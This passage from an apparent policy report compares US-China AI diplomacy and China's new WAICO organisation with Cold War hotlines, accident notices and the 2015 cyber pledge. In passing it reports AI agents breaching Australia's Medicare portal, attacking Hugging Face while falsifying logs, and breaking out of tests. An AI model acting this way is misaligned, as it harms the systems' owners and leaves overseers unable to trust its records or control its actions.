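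China and the United States switched positions in Paris in February 2025. China joined about 60 countries in a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable, while the United States refused and Britain complained that it did not address security enough. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including both powers, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so its endorsement suggests that the declaration placed few restrictions on anyone.

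The summit texts became vaguer about catastrophe, partly because more countries were signing them and partly because France and India wanted their summits to be about investment and development. But China signed the vague texts more readily than the specific one.

### Military AI

China's record on military AI is less negative than people often say. Along with about 60 other governments, it endorsed the call to action at the first international conference, in The Hague. It then declined to endorse the more detailed Seoul blueprint, which included the passage on nuclear weapons. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States was among them. China's decision not to sign there is therefore weaker evidence of a specifically Chinese objection than its decision in Seoul.

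China's papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but define them by five conditions that must all be met. The weapon has to be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. An army could keep almost any drone outside this definition by giving an operator an off switch. The definition still shows that Chinese arms control officials had thought about machines nobody can stop. It also makes it harder to believe that Xi accepted that a person must be involved in every military decision, which is the broadest version of what Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

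### The United Nations

In 2024 the two governments still cooperated on AI at the UN. The United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March, and China led one in July on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the assembly adopted both without a vote. Both are non-binding and exclude military AI. China's resolution also includes a call for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which echoes its complaint about American export controls in words that Washington could accept.

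They disagreed over the next step. On 26 August 2025 the assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel of 40 experts to review evidence and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussion. Neither can give orders to governments. Negotiators also limited both to "the non-military domain", according to the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the resolution.

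The Trump administration objected anyway, and its diplomats said the UN was overreaching. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two Chinese and two American scientists nevertheless sit on the panel in a personal capacity. In July the panel published a preliminary report, in which it promised to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

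China's support for the UN is probably sincere, but it also lets Beijing look responsible without slowing any of its companies. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, most members are developing countries that want access to AI, and no UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory. American refusals have made it easier for China to look responsible, because it needs only to attend and vote yes to seem more cooperative than the United States.

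### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It asks governments to keep AI under human control and to test and assess systems according to their risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and supports a new institution within the UN framework.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed on 26 July 2025. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. That point proposes better risk testing, information sharing about threats, and emergency response. The rest deal largely with infrastructure, data, standards, industry and help for poorer countries.

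China proposed WAICO the same day, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu expected the organisation to start with technical and ethical guidelines and to admit any willing government. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian news agency Interfax reported that Vladimir Putin endorsed it in February 2026.

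### Who joined

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Russian outlet 360.ru listed them.

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
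| Latin America (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |

Two weeks later Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed too, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand are not among the 37 countries named above either, although Thailand's prime minister attended the conference in Shanghai. China is therefore the only member with companies at or near the frontier of AI, and a rule adopted by WAICO would not restrain any American company.

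WAICO has so far attracted 38 countries, roughly a quarter of the approximately 140 that co-sponsored China's UN resolution in 2024. Joining a treaty takes longer than co-sponsoring a resolution, and 38 is a respectable start. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China noted in DigiChina's 2026 forum that Chinese attempts to found technology organisations have rarely done well. She thinks WAICO has more to offer than most, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to obey rules from institutions they had no part in building. She still wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that it is gaining traction.

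China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to ratify it and was still preparing the organisation for full operation. The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month, Vesti reported. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that both the agreement and Russia's decree took effect on 26 November, but it may have confused the two.

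### What WAICO can do

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, so it is not part of the UN. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 19 July says the agreement covers WAICO's functions, structure, decision-making and membership. Official summaries don't explain how members vote or how much influence the host has. Both matter a great deal to a small country that joined to have a say.

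The summaries are clearer about WAICO's powers. Xinhua calls it a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that members may work with others and that joining won't place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development (不必要的约束和限制). That assurance was plainly written to persuade governments that they would give nothing up, though the word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members consider necessary. None of the official accounts mentions a right to inspect laboratories, test models or punish a member.

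Safety has a small place in the mandate.

| Official account | Access, training and industry | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Foreign Ministry on the agreement | International cooperation, "orderly development" | AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| Xinhua on the first three priorities | Training and joint research; matching suppliers with users; a fairer system of global governance | None |
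| Russian government on aims and functions | Wider access, compatible standards, open source | Promotion of safe, ethical and trusted AI |
| Kazakh government on the draft | A smaller technology gap between countries | Common approaches to safe development |

The Foreign Ministry's wording is almost a stock phrase. Chen Jining used nearly the same words about Shanghai when he met Geoffrey Hinton in 2025. According to the Kazakh summary, published by the legal news site Zakon.kz, WAICO is also limited to civilian AI, so it will not cover weapons.

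Ma had said in 2025 that WAICO would begin with guidelines. A year later Xinhua put training and access first. The Chinese organisers evidently learned what potential members wanted, or decided that guidelines would be harder to agree on. WAICO could still address safety through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising such standards among WAICO's main functions. For example, members could adopt the separate identities for AI agents that Framework 3.0 recommends. But standards can also help sell products, and a shared standard based on Chinese systems would make those systems easier to buy.

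Other members also have commercial hopes for WAICO. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko expects it to help promote Russian AI abroad, according to Interfax.

China takes the same approach elsewhere. The AI passages in a statement by leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia and India, cover infrastructure, training and investment, with much of the cooperation "on a voluntary basis", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The chair's recommendations from Xi's conference begin with innovation, industry, open source and data (Beijing Review, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026).

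WAICO is therefore good evidence of what China offers developing countries, but not of whether Xi fears losing control of AI. Even if he did, China would have little reason to make loss of control the main business of a body whose other members don't build frontier models.

### A rival to American groups?

George Chen of The Asia Group sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's members include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and India, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). Schaefer instead compares WAICO to Western-led governance bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and also calls WAICO a pathway for bringing developing countries onto Chinese AI technology.

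Both comparisons are reasonable, but WAICO has some support that a purely Chinese project would lack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came to Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI. His approval helps China present WAICO as an addition to the UN rather than a competitor, though WAICO is not a UN body.

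Johanna Costigan doubts that China will keep its promise of equality. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on Taiwanese data and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese technology. Beijing has promised to respect cultural diversity in AI, but she can't imagine it supporting that project.

### The case for a broad body

Supporters of a broad body can point out that the dangers of AI extend beyond the two countries that build most of it. People in any country can run an open-weight model, and the agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal harmed a country with no part in the US-China talks. Governments that helped write a rule are also more likely to enforce it.

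Checking a deal between the great powers would require help from some of these countries. Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia, and inspectors would need the host countries' permission to count chips there. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, and Washington named all three in its November rule on chip shipments. WAICO could one day give such countries a common way to report how their data centres are being used, though none of the official accounts suggests that it plans to.

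International bodies with broad membership have trouble agreeing on the rules that would matter most for safety. Members without frontier models benefit now from access to AI models, and a limit on open weights would burden them heavily. A country that expects AI to improve its clinics and schools may reasonably care more about those benefits than about a danger its own scientists can't test for.

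### The case for a narrow deal

The US and Chinese governments control most frontier developers, so they could reduce much of the danger by themselves. They would need fewer compromises than a larger group, could keep sensitive details private, and wouldn't have to wait for 38 ratifications. Bilateral talks have also produced more specific results than multilateral ones, namely the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and the incident channel.

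Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in July that China's greater attention to safety could be a "meaningful opening" for the bilateral dialogue. She thought safety might be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests were beginning to overlap, but she was less sure whether China would act on its words.

A narrow deal is fragile, however, because it depends on relations between two governments that are fighting over chips and trade. It also can't bind developers in France, Israel or anywhere else, and other countries might see it as a way for the United States and China to keep the best AI for themselves.

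The governments could combine the two methods by agreeing between themselves first and then inviting others to join. For example, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and more than a hundred countries signed it later.

### Does China have to choose?

So far China has pursued WAICO and talks with the United States at the same time. Xi raised AI with Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and promoted WAICO to other leaders there two days later. His foreign minister signed WAICO's agreement two months after the Beijing summit, and China ratified it thirteen days before the meeting in Shenzhen.

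The two tracks also cover different subjects. China discusses accidents, misuse and early warning with the Americans, and offers developing countries training, standards and open models. The Foreign Ministry has called the bilateral dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance, so it sees the dialogue as consistent with its broader aims. After the ratification, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, again invited more countries to join WAICO, according to *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, a report in the Italian newspaper La Verità. Having both tracks probably strengthens Beijing's position, because if the talks with Washington collapse, China keeps the organisation and can blame the Americans.

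This works only while neither track requires much. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company would publish the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen. The strongest Chinese models might become unavailable to WAICO's members, to whom China has promised open source and equal access. Those members would have had no vote, and could fairly complain that two countries had decided the matter without them. If China accepted such a limit anyway, it would be putting safety ahead of the influence it founded WAICO to gain.

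## Earlier agreements between rivals: hotlines, accident notices and the 2015 cyber pledge

The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements about weapons and accidents for decades while each regarded the other as its main enemy. The United States and China have set up several crisis lines since 1998. Some of these arrangements kept working through wars and changes of government, while others failed almost as soon as they were needed. The differences suggest some of what an agreement on AI would need.

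### A hotline and a promise to report accidents

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive, because staff had to encode, send, decode and translate them. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, Washington wanted to reserve the line mainly for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

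The first hotline was a teleprinter link, so each leader received a written message and could discuss it with advisers before answering. Neither side needed inspectors, since regular test messages showed whether the line worked. President Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. He told Moscow that the American planes heading for the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

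In 1966 and 1968, American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain and Greenland. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but such an explosion could have looked like the start of an attack. In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which has no end date. Each promised to improve its safeguards, to tell the other immediately about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and to give notice of certain missile launches. Either could also ask the other about an unexplained incident.

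Neither government could check whether the other was hiding an accident. But each had a strong reason to report a nuclear explosion, because if it stayed silent, it risked retaliation for an attack it had not launched.

In 1987 Washington and Moscow added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed day and night. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff test the line with human contact every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov accept that it is hard to measure how much the centres have reduced danger, but argue that the centres have proved their worth. The staff handle routine treaty notices as well as urgent messages, which gives them plenty of practice. In November 2024, nearly three years after invading Ukraine, Russia used this channel to warn Washington shortly before firing a new type of missile at a Ukrainian city.

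### Rules for ships, inspectors for missiles

American and Soviet warships harassed each other throughout the 1960s. Captains bumped hulls on purpose, and pilots flew low over ships and practised attacks on them. In one case, a Soviet ship collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan while the Walker was protecting a carrier's flight operations (Pedrozo, 2012).

The US and Soviet navies negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. In *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith says the talks were quick because naval staffs discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. The agreement sets rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea. The two sides give each other three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet once a year.

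Each navy could easily check compliance because it could see what the other did. Officers brought their complaints to the yearly meeting. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after the Americans raised them. The Americans in turn changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers.

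Pedrozo credits the agreement with almost eliminating such behaviour over the next 40 years. But it did not settle who could sail where, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow regarded as its own.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required much more of the United States and the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s each side had missiles in Europe that could reach their targets within minutes, which alarmed both governments and much of the European public. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged data on where the missiles were, watched each other destroy them, and posted inspectors outside certain factories around the clock. Each could also make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and up to ten in the final years, according to the Center for Arms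 Control and Non-Proliferation.

American officials worried about the inspections, because neither side had ever had such access to the other's weapons and sensitive bases. But the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in the first three years, according to the US government's International Information Programs. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit.

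### The calls that China did not answer

The United States and China signed an agreement on military safety at sea in January 1998. It borrowed many provisions from the 1972 accord, including private yearly consultations, but the Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase was associated with the Cold War, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two countries set up a telephone line between their presidents that spring. A year later, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's calls for several days.

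On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days. The Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin and failed.

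The two militaries then spent years negotiating a defence telephone link, which they agreed to in February 2008. To use it, one side requests a call between senior officials, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to *It just rang*, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard's version of an Associated Press report.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

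The link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese officers feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and General Mark Milley used the link to assure them that Trump would not. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) attributes the contrast with 2023 to Chinese officials' belief in 2020 that an American attack might be imminent. They saw no comparable danger in the balloon affair. China could also learn something from Milley's call, whereas Austin's would have required it to explain itself.

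### Why Chinese officials distrust hotlines

Freeman and McFarland take their title from a Chinese argument that a crisis line is like a seat belt for someone who drives too fast. If American commanders know they can defuse an accident by telephone, they may take more risks near China's coast. Beijing would prefer them to stay away. Rules for safe encounters also imply that the Americans have a right to be there. China disputes that right, as Moscow did in the Black Sea.

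Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as an opportunity, because a government that keeps its rival uncertain may win concessions. A quick, reassuring call would give up that advantage. The think tank RAND, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?* (2023), concluded that Beijing uses hotlines to assign blame and stall until it has the most leverage.

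China's political system also slows its replies. The analyst Yun Sun told The Christian Science Monitor that "Picking up the phone is a political statement". Nobody wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. Information and orders mostly flow downwards, and an official who talked to Americans without permission could be accused of foreign influence.

Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China can't safely be as open as the Soviet Union was, because the Soviet Union was the military equal of the United States and China is weaker. Beijing also thinks that American interference with China's core interests, above all Taiwan, causes most crises, and that Washington's interest in crisis lines distracts from this.

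Much of this account comes from Americans interpreting Chinese behaviour, and the record is mixed enough to allow other explanations. An official who doesn't answer may be hiding confusion rather than following a strategy. Freeman and McFarland pass on the risk expert Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-only line for an AI channel. A junior officer could use it to confirm that a message had arrived without giving an answer, so Washington would at least know that Beijing had the facts.

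### The threat behind the 2015 pledge

The agreement on hacking most resembled a limit on AI. For years American officials had accused China of stealing companies' secrets to help Chinese competitors. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced many of the thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, and in May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cybersecurity.

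In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late summer his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, days before Xi's first state visit, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi had already sent a Politburo member, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate.

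On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets that would give its companies an advantage. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the other terms. Each country would respond promptly to requests for help with cybercrime and report on its investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this worked, and the two countries would set up a hotline for disputes. *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015) reports that Obama still threatened sanctions if the hacking continued.

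The 2015 cyber pledge covered less than many people assumed, because it did not restrict ordinary spying. Under the pledge, a government could still steal plans for a fighter jet, or personnel records like the 22 million that hackers had taken from an American government office.

### The fall in hacking and its rival explanations

Neither government created a way to check compliance with the pledge, so outsiders relied mainly on private security companies. The best-known study, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), covered 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It recorded 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks.

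Chinese intrusions peaked at just over 70 a month in September 2013 and had fallen to ten by the beginning of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). This drop of about 86 percent came before Obama and Xi announced their pledge. FireEye's chart appears to count every intrusion still under way in a given month, including some that lasted for years. If so, new intrusions may have started to decline even earlier than the chart suggests.

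FireEye could see only attacks on its own customers, but the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency also reported fewer Chinese attacks. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a decline. When it announced plans that August to lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese hacking.

American officials credited their own pressure for the decline. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said that indictments, sanctions and diplomacy had together worked like a "No trespassing" sign. The timing is consistent with this, since FireEye dated the start of the sustained decline to mid-2014, soon after the indictments.

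It fits Xi's domestic plans equally well. He was centralizing control of the armed forces and punishing officers who used their posts to make money. The indictment alleged that a state-owned company had hired the Shanghai unit to build a secret database of business intelligence. James Lewis of CSIS concluded that Xi was keeping the pledge because he wanted a modern and less corrupt army. Stopping such private jobs did little harm to China as a whole, though individual units lost a lot.

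The two explanations can be combined. An analysis in Lawfare argues that Xi learned what his own hackers were doing when the United States exposed them, and that this helped him discipline them. If so, Washington did change China's behaviour, but partly by helping Xi do something he already wanted to do.

The hackers may instead have become harder to catch. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, thought they had moved from collecting everything to choosing specific targets. They may also have turned to other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016) cites a finding by the Russian company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

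The evidence suggests that careless commercial theft did decline, for reasons that predated the pledge. Another writer in Lawfare cites the same FireEye data as showing a rapid drop after the agreement, but FireEye described the pledge as one point in a longer change. At most, the pledge helped keep the numbers low for a time. Xi may have been willing to make it because he was already restricting such theft.

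### How the pledge broke down

Some hacking continued after the agreement. The security company CrowdStrike detected at least seven Chinese attacks on American technology and drug companies, beginning the next day, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 3* (2017). Between the agreement and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

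It was difficult to prove that any of these attacks broke the promise. The pledge banned theft only if it was meant to help a company, so an investigator had to know what happened to the stolen files afterwards. In one case, the intruders gathered files on navigation software, which either a navy or a commercial rival could use. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) still found little evidence of intrusions that plainly contradicted the wording. The word "knowingly" gave Beijing a further defence, since contractors and criminals carried out some of the hacking.

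By September 2018 an Australian think tank had concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking this promise and similar ones to Australia and Germany. *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* (Segal, 2018) explains that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, which attacked fewer targets with more skill. Segal thought the damage to American interests was a better measure than the number of attacks.

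In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, through which the hackers could reach customers in at least 12 countries. In *Chinese Actors Compromise Global Managed Service Providers*, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), two members of Trump's cabinet, dated the campaign back to at least 2014, so it probably continued through the months when the pledge was working best. They said they were "concerned" that the campaign violated the pledge, while the Justice Department said outright that it did.

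By then the two governments were fighting a trade war, which made it easier for Americans to accuse China and gave Beijing less reason to restrain its hackers. The regular meetings had also stopped. Ministers held three in the first 15 months, but the talks that replaced them under Trump took place only once, in October 2017. The threat of sanctions that had led Xi to negotiate had faded too.

### What Chernobyl offers AI

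A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Moscow did not admit it until two days later, after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power plant. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It took effect a month later, and both the United States and China have joined it.

The convention requires a government to immediately warn any country that may be affected by an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that matter for safety. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later messages add the likely cause, how the accident may develop and what the government is doing about it. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

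The convention therefore settles the matters that the American and Chinese texts on the AI incident channel left open. Its threshold would also suit AI, because a government would report an AI agent that might reach systems abroad, without waiting for proof of serious harm. The duty falls on the state even if a private company owns the plant, so each government has to make its companies report.

The convention has no inspectors or penalties. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced most probably to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and nobody could force it to explain the release. No equivalent monitoring network exists for AI. The closest substitute is the victim's own records, but OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs when they attacked Hugging Face.

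### Conditions that recur

| Agreement | Shared fright | Narrow subject | Way to check | Working-level contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban crisis | Yes | Test messages | Daily | Lasted |
| Accident notices, 1971 | Fear of accidental war | Yes | Partial | Constant since the late 1980s | Lasted |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Collisions | Yes | Each navy sees the other | Yearly meetings | Worked for decades; strained since 2022 |
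| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Chernobyl | Yes | Radiation monitors | Permanent contact points | Lasted, with gaps in reporting |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Missiles minutes away | Yes | Inspectors | Inspectors and a joint commission | Removed the missiles; ended in 2019 |
| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | Limited | Yes | Each military sees the other | Yearly, with suspensions | Weak in crises |
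| US-China defence link, 2008 | Limited | No | Unanswered calls are obvious | Little | Unreliable |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | No, mainly an American threat | Yes, but hard to define | Private companies' data | Lapsed after 2017 | Worked partly, for a short time |

Eight cases can't prove that these conditions cause success. The Soviet agreements also had the advantage that Hu Bo describes, since the two sides were roughly equal. But the pattern is plausible, because rivals who fear the same accident have their own reasons to keep talking, while a country that makes a promise under threat, as China did in 2015, has little reason to keep it once the threat fades.

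AI best meets the condition of a narrow subject, because a promise to report incidents is about as limited as the 1971 agreement. The fright is only partly shared. Chinese officials have warned about AI agents that break out of tests, but the best-known victims so far are American and Australian. Incident reporting can be checked to some extent, since a victim often notices an intrusion, but methods for checking limits on training remain mostly untried between rivals.

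Working-level contact is the weakest of the four. In 2026 trade negotiators led the AI dialogue, and no permanent group of specialists has emerged. An easy remedy, modelled on the 1972 agreement, would be for people who test AI models in both countries to meet privately every year to review the previous year's incidents one by one. But China suspended its maritime talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, so even a technical group would need both leaders to leave it alone during disputes.

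### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching workers cut it up. If a treaty required a country to destroy a dangerous AI model, inspectors could never confirm that no copy remained, because anyone with access to the model's weights could copy them onto ordinary storage devices before deleting the original. Nuclear weapons also need rare material and large factories, whereas people who download an open-weight model can run it without building anything comparable.

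Governments owned the missiles and warships covered by the Soviet agreements, and their officers knew where those weapons were. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they may not know at first what their agents have done, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The Chernobyl convention shows that a state can answer for private operators, but this works best when the state already licenses and inspects them. Companies also compete, so one that reports a failure may lose customers to a rival that stays silent.

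Civilian and military uses of AI are even harder to separate. No business depended on intermediate-range missiles, so their destruction cost neither economy much. A single AI model can write software for a bank, find weaknesses in an enemy's networks and help plan the movement of troops. Negotiators could ban particular uses rather than the model itself, but governments would then have to prove how someone had used it, which investigators struggled to do with the stolen navigation files.
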